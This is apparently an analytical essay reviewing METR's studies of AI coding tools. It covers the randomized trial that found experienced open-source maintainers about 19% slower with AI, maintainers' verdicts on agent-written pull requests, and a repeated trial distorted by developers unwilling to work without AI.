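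Each developer listed bugs, features and other work they wanted to do anyway. METR asked them to split tasks longer than two hours if they could. The developers forecast how long each task would take with and without AI, and METR then assigned it to one of the two conditions with a simulated coin flip. The developers completed 136 tasks with AI allowed and 110 without. Nearly all of them did a fair number of tasks in both conditions, so the comparison is not between two groups of developers who might differ in skill.

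On tasks where AI was allowed, developers could use any AI tool or none. They mostly used Cursor Pro, a code editor with a built-in chat and an agent that can search and edit files and run commands. Their usual models were Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. METR paid for Cursor subscriptions and trained each developer in a 30-minute call. On the other tasks, developers could not use any generative AI, including AI autocomplete.

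Developers recorded their own working time from reading the task to submitting a pull request, and then the time they spent on any changes a reviewer asked for. Time spent waiting for the reviewer did not count. About 12% of the tasks had not been reviewed by the end of the trial, so for those METR used the average time spent on post-review changes in the same condition.

Timing stopped when the work was good enough for the project to accept, which usually requires more than passing a set of tests. METR paid the developers $150 an hour with no bonus for speed, whereas the baseliners on its benchmark tasks had earned extra for working fast.

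### The estimate

To estimate the effect of AI, Becker and colleagues fit this equation to all 246 tasks:

log T = α + β × AI + δ × log F + ε

T is the time a task took, AI is 1 if the developer could use AI and 0 otherwise, and F is the developer's forecast of the time without AI. The constant α sets the overall level, δ measures how closely actual times follow the forecasts, and ε is the unexplained variation. The relative change in completion time with AI is e^β − 1. The estimate of β was about 0.17, so developers took about 19% longer with AI.

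The equation includes the forecast as a measure of difficulty. Developers made their forecasts before the coin flip, so the assignment could not have influenced the forecasts. The tasks with AI allowed happened to be slightly harder, with an average forecast of 116 minutes without AI, compared with 106 minutes for the others. Comparing average times without adjusting for this difference gives a slowdown of 34%.

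In a February 2026 update on its productivity research, METR (2026) gives the confidence interval as +2% to +39%. This interval barely excludes zero, and it includes both trivial and serious slowdowns. Times were longer with AI across nearly the whole range from the quickest tasks to the slowest, so a few extreme tasks do not explain the result.

### The gap between belief and measurement

Becker and colleagues also asked 34 economics experts and 54 machine-learning experts to predict the result. They described the trial to them in detail, including how much experience the developers had with AI, and paid them more for accurate predictions. Everyone expected AI to save time:

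| | Change in completion time with AI |
|---|---|
| Economics experts' forecast | −39% |
| Machine-learning experts' forecast | −38% |
| Developers' forecast before the tasks | −24% |
| Developers' estimate after the trial | −20% |
| Measured effect | +19% |

The developers' estimate after the trial is the most surprising because they had just done the work. If a task would take an hour without AI, a 19% slowdown means it takes 71 minutes with AI. A developer who thinks AI saved 20% of the time believes the task would have taken 89 minutes without it.

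In an account of how it communicated the result, METR (2025) writes that it considered emphasizing this gap instead of the slowdown because the evidence for the gap is stronger. Even if the true effect were at the favorable end of the interval, a slowdown of 2%, the developers would still have been wrong by more than 20 percentage points. METR decided to report the slowdown prominently anyway, partly because that result is in some tension with its own work on time horizons.

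The developers misjudged AI's overall effect on their speed, but they were fairly good at estimating how long tasks would take. Their forecasts correlated with the actual times at 0.59 without AI and 0.64 with it. They also had some idea of where AI would help, since it did not slow them down on the tasks where they had predicted the largest savings, a third or more.

Screen recordings offer some clues about why. Becker and colleagues labeled what developers were doing about every ten seconds and had 84 hours of usable video. When developers could use AI, they spent a smaller share of their time writing code, reading and searching for information. Instead, they wrote prompts, waited for answers and reviewed them, and were idle somewhat more often. In *METR's AI productivity study is really good*, Goedecke suggests that working with AI takes less mental effort, so the time seems to pass faster.

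Philipp Burckhardt, who took part in the trial, helps run stdlib, a large JavaScript library for scientific computing. In *Using AI in the development of stdlib*, he writes that he estimated at the end of the trial that AI had made him 20–30% faster. He now thinks it may not have helped as much as he believed, and may even have slowed him down. His explanation is that watching an agent build a working tool in seconds is memorable, while the time spent checking and correcting its work comes in many small pieces that are easy to forget.

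None of this establishes why the developers misjudged their speed, but their mistake is a good reason to distrust surveys in which developers report how much time AI saves them, even on projects they know well.

### Explanations tied to context

Becker and colleagues examined 21 possible reasons for the slowdown and found evidence for five of them. Three concern context: the developers' familiarity with their projects, the projects' size and age, and knowledge that nobody had written down. The trial was too small to test so many explanations rigorously, and Becker and colleagues call this part of their analysis speculative.

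The evidence on familiarity included numerical data as well as developers' comments. In the second half of the trial, developers rated their experience with each type of task from 1 ("never done this type of task before") to 5 (expert). AI slowed them down more on tasks they rated 4 or 5 than on the others. It also slowed them down more on tasks they said they could do entirely from memory than on tasks where they expected to look things up.

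Both ratings mix context with skill. Someone can be an expert at writing tests without knowing a particular project. One developer thought AI had saved him three hours because he had never used Git hooks, which are scripts that run automatically at certain points when a developer uses Git, the version-control system. Many people who have never seen his project know how to write Git hooks. In another case, AI supplied context that even the developer lacked, by finding a testing function in the project that he did not know existed.

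The breakdown therefore suggests that AI helps developers less when they already know how to do the task, however they learned it. It cannot show how much the slowdown depends on knowing the project, because all 16 developers knew their projects.

The developers' context could still have contributed to the slowdown. In *Why Agent Hype can fall short of reality*, a talk about the trial, Becker (2025) points out that an expert may already know the solution and only need to type it in, so explaining the task to an AI model adds work. Goedecke, a software engineer, finds familiarity the most convincing explanation for the same reason. When he reads a bug report about code he knows well, he can sometimes almost dictate the fix.

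This fits the times from METR's internal issues. A job that took a maintainer 5 minutes took a baseliner more than an hour. An AI tool that needs 15 minutes of prompting and checking would save the baseliner more than 45 minutes but add 10 minutes to the maintainer's work, even if it produced the same code for both.

The evidence on size and age is weaker. Developers said AI did worse in large, complicated code, where it sometimes changed unrelated parts of a file. Becker and colleagues also compare their result with earlier experiments on small, self-contained tasks. In one, by Peng and colleagues, developers wrote a basic web server 56% faster with AI. But those experiments differed from METR's in people, models and tasks, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of a large codebase.

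Other earlier studies complicate the context explanation. Becker and colleagues list three that covered experienced developers working on familiar code, and all three found that AI increased output. These studies measured output in lines of code, commits or pull requests. AI can increase those counts without getting more work done, by making code wordier or splitting a change into smaller pieces. This could explain why the results differ from METR's, but so could differences in the people and tools.

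The evidence about unwritten knowledge comes entirely from developers' reports. One said that AI behaved like a new contributor and did not choose the right place to make a change. Another said that the model lacked information about an odd case of backward compatibility, so it could not determine that a particular line had to stay. He found such information very hard to give to the model.

Burckhardt had the same problem at stdlib. He was impressed that the agent could follow the project's coding conventions and fix formatting errors on its own, but it started each time with no understanding of the whole system. He thinks agents can often do the first 80% of a task, such as the main logic and a set of tests. He says the developer's own knowledge of the project is still necessary for the rest, which includes rare cases, unwritten design rules, and reusing existing functions.

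His examples also show that the help was uneven. For a script that handled GitHub issues, AI saved him from looking up the commands of a tool he rarely uses. On its first attempt, it wrote an almost perfect rule for checking the project's code. On another such rule, it made no progress while he watched and repeatedly tried to correct it. In hindsight, he thinks he should have thrown the code away and either started again or written it himself.

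### Unreliable output and excessive optimism

The two other likely explanations have less to do with context. AI output was unreliable, and developers expected too much from it.

Developers accepted fewer than 44% of Cursor's suggestions. Three quarters of them said they read every line of AI-generated code, and 56% said they often had to make major changes to it. On the recorded tasks, they spent about 9% of their time reviewing and cleaning up AI output. One developer spent at least an hour trying to solve a problem with AI before undoing all the changes and doing the work by hand.

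Excessive optimism helps explain why the developers kept using AI even when it slowed them down. Most apparently did not notice the slowdown. Nobody had to use AI, so developers who noticed would probably have stopped whenever it slowed them down, keeping the average effect close to zero at worst.

These problems are probably worse for people with a lot of context. Everyone spends time checking suggestions, but a maintainer loses less time than someone with less context would by rejecting one and writing the code herself. If she overestimates how much AI helps, she will keep using it on tasks she would finish faster without it.

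### Explanations with weaker support

Becker and colleagues found unclear evidence for ten explanations and evidence against six others. The table omits three of the unclear explanations, which concern the choice of developers, their skill with AI and the choice of tasks, because critics have raised them as objections.

| Possible explanation | Main evidence | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Being in a trial made developers overuse AI | Some said it did, but there was no clear link between how they described their use and the slowdown | Unclear |
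| AI made tasks grow | Developers wrote 47% more code per forecast hour with AI (p = 0.16), but those who noticed tasks growing slowed down less | Unclear |
| Developers chose the order of their tasks | Nobody reported leaving AI tasks for times when they had less energy, but METR could not rule it out | Unclear |
| Developers traded speed for ease | Some found AI less tiring, and 69% kept using Cursor after the trial | Unclear |
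| First versions were worse with AI | Changes after review took 15 minutes with AI and 9 without, which could be chance | Unclear |
| AI was slow to respond | Developers spent about 4% of their time waiting for it | Unclear |
| The tools did not get the best out of the models | Cursor made fairly light use of the models, and the trial did not test more intensive methods | Unclear |
| The editor was unfamiliar | Developers who used similar editors in both conditions slowed down by 24% | Unlikely |
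| Developers ignored the rules or avoided AI | They used AI on 84% of recorded tasks that allowed it, and on 3 of 54 that did not | Unlikely |
| Developers left some tasks unfinished | Those who dropped none by accident slowed down by 21% | Unlikely |
| Developers misreported their time | On the same tasks, recordings gave a 25% slowdown and self-reports 24% | Unlikely |
| The statistical method was unsuitable | Four other methods gave similar results | Unlikely |
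| The models were outdated | Most tasks used leading models of the time | Unlikely |

If tasks grew in scope, that would matter most for interpreting the result. A developer who spends 19% longer but delivers a better-tested change with more features may not have lost any productivity. The extra code is some evidence that this happened, but the difference could easily be due to chance, and more lines do not necessarily mean more useful work.

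### Objections and replies

Sixteen developers is a small sample, and the trial can't represent software development as a whole. But the number of tasks also matters, because METR randomized tasks rather than developers. Becker and colleagues got similar intervals when they accounted for similarities among tasks done by the same person, although one method that also resampled the developers gave a somewhat wider interval. Becker agrees that a small study should change people's beliefs only modestly.

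It is less certain that the result applies to other developers. *Modelling variation in the METR uplift study*, a 2026 reanalysis, allows for different results in similar trials with other people, tools and tasks. Under several assumptions about how much the results would differ, some taken from medical and economic trials, the probability that the average effect is a slowdown is between 66% and 79%. The estimate for METR's own trial hardly changes. A single trial can't show how much the effect varies between trials, so the probability depends heavily on these assumptions. The reanalysis still shows that one can accept METR's measurement and be unsure that AI slowed down experienced developers in general.

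Willison (2025) suspects that the trial mainly measured a learning curve. He points out that 56% of the participants had never used Cursor and that one of those who gained the most from AI was the most experienced with it. In a reply that Willison quotes, trial co-author Nate Rush notes that some earlier studies found gains among developers who had no more experience with their tools than METR's participants had. More than 90% of METR's participants already had reasonable experience prompting language models, which most outside reviewers had considered the important skill. Rush adds that people who rely on AI for years may get slower without it, which would make AI look more helpful even if it was no better.

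The data on practice also support Rush's view. Developers who had used Cursor before slowed down about as much as those who had not, and leaving out each developer's first eight AI tasks made little difference. The paper reported a speedup of roughly 25% for the one developer with more than 50 hours of Cursor experience. After publication, a second developer told METR that he had misreported his experience and had used Cursor for over 100 hours. He was slower with AI, and including him brings the estimate for this group to about zero. Two people are too few to show the effect of long practice, and Rush accepts that some skills may take hundreds of hours to learn.

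The effect also varied between developers, with 12 of the 16 slowing down and four speeding up. These differences could be pure chance, so they don't show that some developers had learned to use AI well. Each developer completed only about 15 tasks, so the margin of error for one person is roughly four times as large as for the whole trial. Noise of that size would make four or five developers appear faster even if AI had slowed everyone down by exactly 19%.

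Participants said their tasks were typical of their normal work but on the small side. The tasks also did not include reviewing other people's code or discussing designs. Becker and colleagues do not know which way this biases the result, because short, clearly defined tasks are easier for both AI and experts. Burckhardt suggests that developers may have proposed tasks they thought would suit AI. That should have favored AI, and would make the slowdown more surprising.

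Developers could also have left such tasks off their lists to avoid the risk of doing them by hand, or people who depended on AI might not have joined at all. Becker and colleagues heard no such concerns during recruitment, though one participant later said he would be unlikely to take part again for this reason. The problem became serious when METR repeated the trial with newer tools.

Hourly pay gave developers little reason to hurry. Becker replies that most employees work under similar conditions, and he saw nothing in the recordings to convince him that people were working slowly on purpose. Pay could explain the slowdown only if it made people slower specifically when they used AI, for example by making them more willing to wait for an agent or experiment with it.

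Burckhardt mainly objects that timing and recording one task at a time made developers supervise the agent when they could have been doing something else. He has since switched to giving an agent a larger task and reviewing the result later. METR did let participants work on several tasks at once, and asked them to count only time spent actively working. But the trial mostly tested people working alongside an agent, so it provides little evidence about the gains from running agents in the background.

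Goedecke raises a different limitation, which is that almost all the projects METR named are libraries or compilers. Other software depends on them, so their maintainers set a high standard for changes. He expects AI to do better on something like a dashboard for a start-up. A company's internal software could require about as much context as the trial's projects, but the company might still accept code that these maintainers would send back.

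### What the trial can say about horizons

The trial compared maintainers using AI with maintainers working without it. It included no newcomers, so it did not measure the context gap. A 19% slowdown is compatible with a gap of 2 or a gap of 20, so the result cannot be used to convert a time horizon from newcomers' hours to maintainers' hours.

The trial also did not measure how often an agent succeeds alone, since the developers gave the AI instructions, corrected its mistakes and could take over at any point. METR separately ran an agent on issues from two of the same projects. Becker also notes that METR works hard to get good results from models on its benchmarks, and that Cursor may have got less out of the same models.

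The slowdown is consistent with Claude 3.7 Sonnet's one-hour horizon. The tasks in the trial took two hours on average. For an agent with a one-hour horizon and the slope used in earlier examples (β = 0.86), METR's formula predicts success on about 36% of tasks that take a person two hours. If a newcomer would need four hours for what the developers did in two, the predicted success rate falls to 23%.

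Suppose a developer lets an agent try each two-hour task first and does the work by hand whenever it fails. At a success rate of 36%, this saves time only if prompting, waiting and checking take less than 43 minutes per task. At 23%, the limit is 28 minutes. This calculation is crude, since a failed attempt may still leave some useful code and a successful one may still need editing. But it shows how a model could have a long time horizon and still slow experienced people down.

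Becker guesses that suggestions might have to be correct 95–99% of the time before developers could accept them quickly without much checking, but this is not a result of the trial. For an agent with a one-hour horizon at a 50% success rate, the same formula gives a horizon of about two minutes at 95%, although the formula is least reliable at such extremes.

Becker also proposes a reason unrelated to success rates. An AI may be able to do one part of a job faster than the developer but not the next part, which requires knowing exactly how the first was done. The developer then has to study the AI's work before continuing, and doing both parts herself may be quicker. A benchmark that scores each task separately does not include this extra time.

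In the trial, success on benchmarks did not translate into time saved for these developers, who already had the context. Becker and colleagues write that their results are consistent with AI substantially speeding up people who work on unfamiliar code. Testing that would require newcomers to do the same tasks with and without AI. Comparing the newcomers' times without AI to the maintainers' would also measure the context gap on tasks of about two hours, a length for which METR has no measurements from its own repository.

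## Agent code judged by the maintainers of the project

The randomized trial did not show how much of the developers' work an agent can do alone. METR later ran two studies in which agents worked without help and people then judged whether the project could accept the result. In the first, no solution was ready to merge, even among those that passed the project's tests. In the second, maintainers would have accepted about 39% of the agents' test-passing solutions, compared with 68% of solutions written by people.

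Code can pass tests without being fit to merge. Tests check that the code behaves as the issue requires. A maintainer also wants a change to include its own tests and documentation, follow the project's conventions, leave other features working and make sense to other developers. METR's time horizons mostly rely on automatic scoring, so a stricter standard would shorten them even if the human completion times stayed the same.

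### Issues from the trial's projects

METR's *Research Update*, published in August 2025, covers 18 issues from two of the trial's projects. Fifteen came from stdlib, the JavaScript library that Burckhardt helps run, and three from Hypothesis, a Python testing library. The issues had taken maintainers between 20 minutes and four hours, averaging 1.3 hours. METR considered only issues for which the original developer had written tests, and started with the shortest, so the sample may favor clearly defined work.

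For each issue, METR prepared a working copy of the project from just before the fix, with the necessary software installed. The agent was Claude 3.7 Sonnet with basic tools for editing files and running commands. It could start immediately, as a maintainer could, but could not see the tests. METR excluded several runs in which the agent found the original fix on GitHub.

The agent passed all the tests in 38% of runs, with a margin of error of 19 percentage points. METR's staff then picked one run per issue at random and reviewed 15 of these by hand. Four of the 15 had passed the tests. None was ready to merge, and every one had at least three of the five kinds of defect that the reviewers looked for:

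| Defect | Failed the tests (11 solutions) | Passed the tests (4 solutions) |
|---|---|---|
| Main function missing or wrong | 100% | 25% |
| Too few tests of its own | 91% | 100% |
| Documentation missing or below standard | 89% | 75% |
| Formatting or typing errors | 73% | 75% |
| Other problems, such as verbose or fragile code | 64% | 50% |

Except in the first row, solutions that passed the tests were about as flawed as those that failed. But four solutions is a small sample. If half of all test-passing solutions were fit to merge, all four in such a sample would be unfit about 6% of the time.

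METR estimated that a person would need 42 minutes on average to make an agent's solution mergeable, or 26 minutes if it had passed the tests. The second figure is about a third of the time the maintainers took to do the work from scratch. Even flawed solutions might therefore save time, but the estimates exclude time spent writing the prompt, waiting for the agent and finding out what is wrong. The estimates are also rough, because METR's staff made them by comparing each solution with the original fix, without input from the people who wrote those fixes.

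### Whether the issues gave enough context

METR considers it unlikely that an agent failed simply because an issue was too brief or relied on a private conversation. Both projects discuss their work in public, their code is well organized and documented, and METR's staff read all 18 issues without finding any that required private knowledge.

This is a good argument that the agent could have found what it needed, but context could still have made a difference, because it includes things written down in the project that an outsider doesn't know to look for. One stdlib issue asked for a function that cuts text without splitting emoji or other compound characters. The agent's version passed the tests, but it counted the characters with new code when stdlib already had a function for that. Burckhardt had said that reusing existing functions depends on a developer's knowledge of the project.

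In another case, the written record may really have been incomplete. An issue asked for a function that applies an operation to each element of a list. The agent's version returned the list, while the maintainer's returned nothing. METR's reviewer noted that neither the instructions nor the tests specified which was correct. A regular contributor would probably have known what similar functions in stdlib do.

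The test results are also evidence on whether maintainers' or newcomers' working time better predicts an agent's success. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet's one-hour horizon and the slope from earlier examples, METR's formula predicts 44% success on tasks that take maintainers 1.3 hours, close to the 38% of runs that passed. If newcomers needed 12 times as long as the maintainers, as on METR's internal issues, the formula would predict only 9% using newcomers' times. The results would still be consistent, within the margin of error, with newcomers taking up to about four times as long.

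One possible reason is that the gap is small at this length. Another is that the model had seen these public projects in training. In a footnote, METR suggests that these issues might be easier than benchmark tasks of the same length because maintainers' times are shorter than newcomers'. That seems backwards, since a maintainer should get more done in an hour than a newcomer.

If success means being fit to merge, however, the longer times fit the results better. Zero successes in 15 would be extremely unlikely at the 44% rate implied by maintainers' times, but unsurprising at the 9% implied if the tasks took 12 times as long. Maintainers' times fit the results only under the looser standard. Maintainers also judged the models' work on METR's internal issues, so the stricter standard may explain much of the apparent fit with contractors' times there.

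### Maintainers' verdicts on SWE-bench solutions

For its second study, published in March 2026, METR recruited four active maintainers from three SWE-bench Verified projects: two from scikit-learn and one each from Sphinx and pytest. They reviewed 296 agent solutions and 47 human-written ones that the projects had already merged. The solutions covered 95 issues, and the agents used five models from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to Claude Sonnet 4.5.

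The maintainers worked on GitHub as they normally would and did not know who or what had written each solution. METR asked them to overlook missing tests, which had been one of the most common defects in the earlier study. They had no access to the projects' automatic checks, but METR told them the solutions had passed a set of tests. For each solution, they decided whether to accept it or request changes, gave the main reason for any rejection, and rated how close it was to being mergeable.

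METR counted solutions that failed the tests as rejected. This could be unfair to the agents, because OpenAI later found flawed tests in many of the benchmark's harder issues. But when METR checked 31 failed solutions to 27 issues, it found only one issue where the tests had rejected a valid solution. Correcting for errors at that rate hardly changed the results.

The maintainers accepted only 68% of the human solutions, even though their projects had merged all of them. To allow for this strictness, METR divided each model's acceptance rate by the human one:

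adjusted rate = share of issues with an accepted solution / 0.68

A model with accepted solutions to 34% of issues therefore gets an adjusted rate of 50%. The test scores need no adjustment because every human solution passes the tests.

Acceptance was on average 24.2 percentage points below the test scores after the adjustment (standard error 2.7) and 34.9 points below without it. These gaps imply that the agents passed the tests on about 58% of issues and had an acceptable solution to about 23%. The adjustment divides the 23% by 0.68, which gives about 34%, or 24 points below 58%.

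The division is correct if maintainers reject 32% of acceptable solutions regardless of who wrote them, and never accept a bad one. Maintainers may have recognized some of the human solutions, which would make 68% too high and the adjusted gap too large. The 68% is also uncertain because it comes from only 47 solutions. A standard 95% interval runs from 54% to 80%, which would put the adjusted gap between about 16 and 29 points. METR's standard error does not include this uncertainty, but the gap is large enough that including it would not eliminate the gap.

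METR also calculated time horizons under both standards:

| Model | Solutions that passed the tests | Horizon by tests (minutes) | Horizon by maintainers' verdict (minutes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (older version) | 30 | 4 | 2 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 51 | 31 | 6 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 60 | 35 | 4 |
| GPT-5 | 61 | 39 | 2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 63 | 50 | 8 |

The human times are the same in both columns, so the drop from 50 to 8 minutes for Claude Sonnet 4.5 comes entirely from the change in how success is defined. The two-minute horizons are extrapolations, because they fall below METR's shortest assigned time.

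Part of the drop is probably due to strict reviewing. METR appears to have fitted these curves to the maintainers' unadjusted decisions, and maintainers accepted only 68% of human solutions. Assuming the slope from the earlier examples, Claude Sonnet 4.5 would reach half the human acceptance rate on tasks of about 17 minutes, which is still only a third of its horizon as measured by tests.

METR also asked the maintainers how long each change would take them from scratch, but it based the horizons on the SWE-bench time labels. Horizons fitted to the maintainers' estimates would be closer to horizons measured in high-context time.

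### Whether acceptance is improving more slowly

After the adjustment, test scores rose faster than acceptance by 9.6 percentage points a year. METR treats this as weak evidence because the standard error is 5.5 points. When only models that were the best available at their release are included, the difference falls to 4.1 points, with a standard error of 12.1. In scikit-learn, acceptance rose faster than test scores.

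Acceptance might lag behind test scores because a model can improve enough to pass the tests before its code is good enough for a strict reviewer. Claude Opus 4 had only slightly more accepted solutions than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but many more that passed the tests and fell short only on code quality. Claude Sonnet 4.5 then improved mainly on code quality.

Entropic Thoughts' *Are LLMs not getting better?* goes further and argues that models had not improved at programming for over a year. It compares ways of predicting each model's acceptance rate from the others' and finds a smaller squared error for a flat line (0.0100) than for METR's rising one (0.0129). But with only five data points, a flat line can easily have the smaller error even if the true trend is upward. One of the five is GPT-5, which METR found much weaker on code quality than the Anthropic models. The comparison gives good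 reason to distrust the estimated slope but is poor evidence that progress stopped.

### Context or general quality

Some of the maintainers' objections would apply in any project, such as that the code is verbose or does not fix the bug. Others depend on context, such as that the code breaks a convention only regular contributors know. Many involve both. Any good developer knows that a public function needs documentation, but the required form varies by project. A careful outsider can try to avoid side effects by searching for code that relies on the part she is changing, while a maintainer may remember that code.

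Neither METR study separates the two. The 2026 study puts verbose code and departures from a project's standards in the same category. In principle, context could account for nearly all of the rejections in that category and many of those for breaking other code, or for very few of either.

The agent's instructions in the 2025 study included running any formatting checks the project had, yet 11 of the 15 solutions had formatting or typing errors. Missing information is a poor explanation for those errors. The instructions did not cover documentation, so the agent had to infer from existing files what the project expected.

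A more direct test is to tell the agent what the reviewer wants. *SWE-Gate* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) has 303 repair tasks in 75 Python projects, built around requirements from real review comments, such as keeping an interface compatible with older code. One set of tests checks the repair and another checks the reviewer's requirement. Agents attempted each task once with the requirement in their instructions and once without it.

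GPT-5.5 violated the requirement in 45% of its working repairs when it lacked information about it, and in 30% when it had that information. The information therefore eliminated about a third of the violations, and roughly a quarter for two other capable models. If a one-third reduction applied to METR's adjusted gap, it would account for about 8 of the 24 points.

That is only a rough guide to the role of context. He and his colleagues excluded requests about formatting, naming and documentation, which are often matters of project convention. They also transferred the requirements to new settings, so a skilled outsider might have guessed some of them. The violations that remained are easier to interpret, because the agent was shown the requirement and still did not meet it.

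*Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) gives another example of failure despite instructions. In this benchmark from Cognition, which sells a coding agent, maintainers define what would stop them from merging a change, and the agents receive the project's guidelines on tests, formatting and style. One task asked for a function that all warnings should go through. Claude Opus 4.8 consistently used it for the first line of a long warning and printed the rest the old way. The output was correct but would break if somebody later changed where warnings go. Foreseeing that takes general engineering judgment more than knowledge of the project.

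On METR's internal issues, three of the four baseliners' solutions were good enough to merge, although the baseliners, who were new to the code, took far longer than the maintainers. They had evidently found enough context by reading the code. If newcomers attempted the SWE-bench issues and maintainers reviewed their work blind, the rejection rate would show how much context matters for people who already have the general skill. Neither METR study included such a group.

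Evidence from ordinary projects is harder to interpret. Russo (2026), in *For Coding Agents, the Repository Matters*, compared agent and human pull requests in the same 280 GitHub projects. The time to merge or close a pull request varied more between projects for agents than for humans, with 1.76 times the variance, and rejection also varied more. Agents might lack the context that some projects demand. But projects also differ in how they treat agents, and a lenient project may accept careless code that a strict one would reject.

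METR's acceptance rates also don't measure whether an agent knows a project's priorities, because both studies used issues that the projects had already decided to resolve. An agent that chose its own work would need that knowledge. *Where Do AI Coding Agents Fail?* (2026) sorts 600 rejected agent pull requests by reason. In 31%, the problem was with the pull request as a whole, for example because it duplicated other work or added a feature that the maintainers did not want. Faults in the code accounted for 22%. In a sample of 92 rejections, *On the Use of Agentic Coding* (2025) attributes only 4.4% to technical problems with the approach or the code.

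### No second attempt

A post on emptysqua.re objects to treating the rejections as evidence of incompetence, since human contributors rarely get everything right the first time and agents might also succeed after some discussion with the maintainers. METR agrees, and says it is not claiming a fundamental limit on what agents can do.

The comparison with human solutions is uneven for the same reason. OpenAI points out that merged code in open-source projects often results from long exchanges between maintainers and contributors. The 68% acceptance rate is therefore for finished human work, while the agents' rate is for first drafts. The adjustment corrects for strict reviewers but not for this difference.

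When METR counted every test-passing solution that maintainers rated more than 80% of the way to being mergeable, the unadjusted gap fell from 34.9 to 23.8 points. Nearly a third of the gap therefore came from solutions that needed only modest changes.

Revision takes time, however. In the randomized trial, developers working without AI spent an average of 9 minutes on changes after review, whereas METR roughly estimates that repairing an agent's test-passing solution takes 26 minutes. An agent could make many of these repairs itself, but a maintainer would first have to read the code and explain what was wrong. If the problem was an unwritten convention, the explanation would give the agent exactly the context it lacked. A high success rate after feedback would therefore show that agents can use such context once a maintainer has spent the time to provide it.

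### Newer models

The 2025 study used only Claude 3.7 Sonnet, whose time horizon was about a twelfth of Claude Opus 4.6's in early 2026. The newest model in the second study, Claude Sonnet 4.5, came out in September 2025. The acceptance rates are therefore weak evidence of the absolute performance of models from late 2026.

Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) provides more recent scores. In October, Claude Opus 5.5 scored 45.5% and GPT-6 Astra 42.8% on tasks whose instructions leave the agent to infer many requirements. A solution scores zero if it fails any requirement the maintainers consider essential, and otherwise earns credit for quality. The share of solutions that met every essential requirement must therefore be at least as high as the score. On the previous version of the benchmark, which had smaller tasks and fewer essential requirements, Claude Opus 5.5 scored 54.6%.

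These scores are not comparable with METR's acceptance rates. The tasks are much harder than typical SWE-bench issues, and Cognition grades solutions with tests and AI reviewers that apply the maintainers' criteria. But the scores show that the best models of late 2026 still often fail to meet maintainers' requirements on difficult work.

Maintainers' accounts are mixed. De Icaza (2026) writes in *What Maintaining SwiftTerm Taught Me About AI Contributions* that AI fixes to his terminal library went from plainly wrong to roughly right within about a year. Lamb (2026) writes in *Reviewing the AI PR Deluge, Late 2026* that he still sees a lot of AI code in the database project DataFusion that works but solves the wrong problem or treats only a symptom. He suspects that most of it came from short prompts with little human checking, so it probably understates what the same models could do with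 a maintainer's instructions.

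## The repeated trial and later evidence on work in familiar projects

A maintainer who works with an agent can give it instructions and context that it would otherwise lack. Working with AI did not save developers time in the first randomized trial, but they were using AI from early 2025. In August 2025, METR began a second trial, which Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026) describe in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*. This time, developers appeared to finish somewhat faster with AI, but so many were unwilling to work without it that METR considers the data unreliable.

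### A larger trial with newer tools

In the second trial, METR collected data on more than 800 tasks from 57 developers working on 143 open-source projects. Ten had taken part in the first trial. METR recruited the other 47 from a more varied set of projects, some of them smaller, newer and less mature. As in the first trial, the developers worked on their own tasks, and METR randomized which ones they could use AI for. It paid them $50 an hour, down from $150.

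The tools had also changed. Most participants in the first trial used Cursor. During 2025, more open-source developers began using agents such as Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, which can do much of a task without supervision.

The table compares METR's estimates from the two trials. The last column, which is not in METR's post, applies them to a task that takes two hours without AI.

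| Group | Change in completion time with AI | 95% interval | Two-hour task with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| First trial, 16 developers | +19% | +2% to +39% | 143 minutes |
| Second trial, 10 returning developers | −18% | −38% to +9% | 98 minutes |
| Second trial, 47 new recruits | −4% | −15% to +9% | 115 minutes |

A negative figure means that developers were faster with AI. METR's wording is confusing, because it reports "a speedup of -18%", and some secondary accounts get the direction wrong. For example, a repost of METR's announcement on conffab.com includes a graph description that gives the first trial's result as a speedup. Other posts get the direction right but overstate the finding. *METR's developer productivity research* (2026) corrects claims that METR found an 18% productivity boost. That figure comes from only ten people, and its interval includes a 9% slowdown.

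Both intervals from the second trial include zero, so neither result alone shows that AI saved time. The change since the first trial is harder to attribute to chance. If the estimates are independent, the returning developers' result differs from the first trial's by about 2.3 standard errors, and the new recruits' by about 2.1. But these comparisons don't isolate the effect of better tools, because six of the original developers didn't return and the new recruits worked on different projects.

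The new recruits' estimated gain from AI was smaller than the returning developers', even though the recruits' projects were smaller and younger. One might expect the opposite if context were the main reason for the 2025 slowdown, but the difference is only about one standard error, so it is weak evidence either way.

### How the largest gains went missing

METR could measure AI's effect only on tasks that developers were willing to risk doing without AI. Cases where AI helped most could drop out of the data at three points.

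More developers than in the earlier trial declined to join because they did not want to do half their work without AI. Those who expected AI to save them the most time had the strongest reason to decline. Developers who joined chose which tasks to submit, and 30–50% of those surveyed said they had held some back because they did not want to do them without AI. One developer told METR that he avoided issues that AI could finish in two hours but that would take him 20.

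Some developers were less likely to finish a task if METR had assigned it to be done without AI, and one developer finished none of their no-AI tasks.

Random assignment makes the two conditions comparable only among the tasks that developers submit, so it cannot correct for missing developers or tasks. Suppose AI cuts completion time by 4% on three quarters of a developer's tasks and by 50% on the rest, but the developer submits only the first group. The trial would show a 4% reduction, while the average reduction across all the developer's tasks, on the logarithmic scale that METR uses, would be 18%.

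Unfinished tasks make the two conditions less comparable. If developers working without AI abandon the tasks that take longest, the ones they finish will be unusually quick, which makes AI look less helpful than it is.

The pay cut to $50 an hour probably made all of this worse, since participants were compensated less for giving up a useful tool. METR concludes from interviews and surveys that the main cause was higher expectations of AI.

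Selection would hide large gains only if developers can tell where AI helps. In the first trial, they overestimated its overall effect but had some idea of which tasks suited it. The missing tasks, including the 20-hour issues that nobody timed, therefore probably had larger gains than the others, though perhaps not as large as developers expected.

### Recording time with several agents

Some developers also found it hard to say how long a task had taken, because they often worked on something unrelated while an agent was running. Suppose a developer spends 10 minutes writing instructions, does other work for 40 minutes, and then spends 10 minutes checking the result. She finishes the task an hour after starting it but has worked on it for only 20 minutes.

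Suppose a developer takes an hour to finish a task with AI but spends 40 minutes of that hour on other work. If she records an hour, the 40 minutes are wrongly counted as time spent on the AI-assisted task. If she records 20 minutes, the record leaves out any time she lost on the other work by switching back and forth. How to divide her time between tasks is even less clear when she runs several agents at once.

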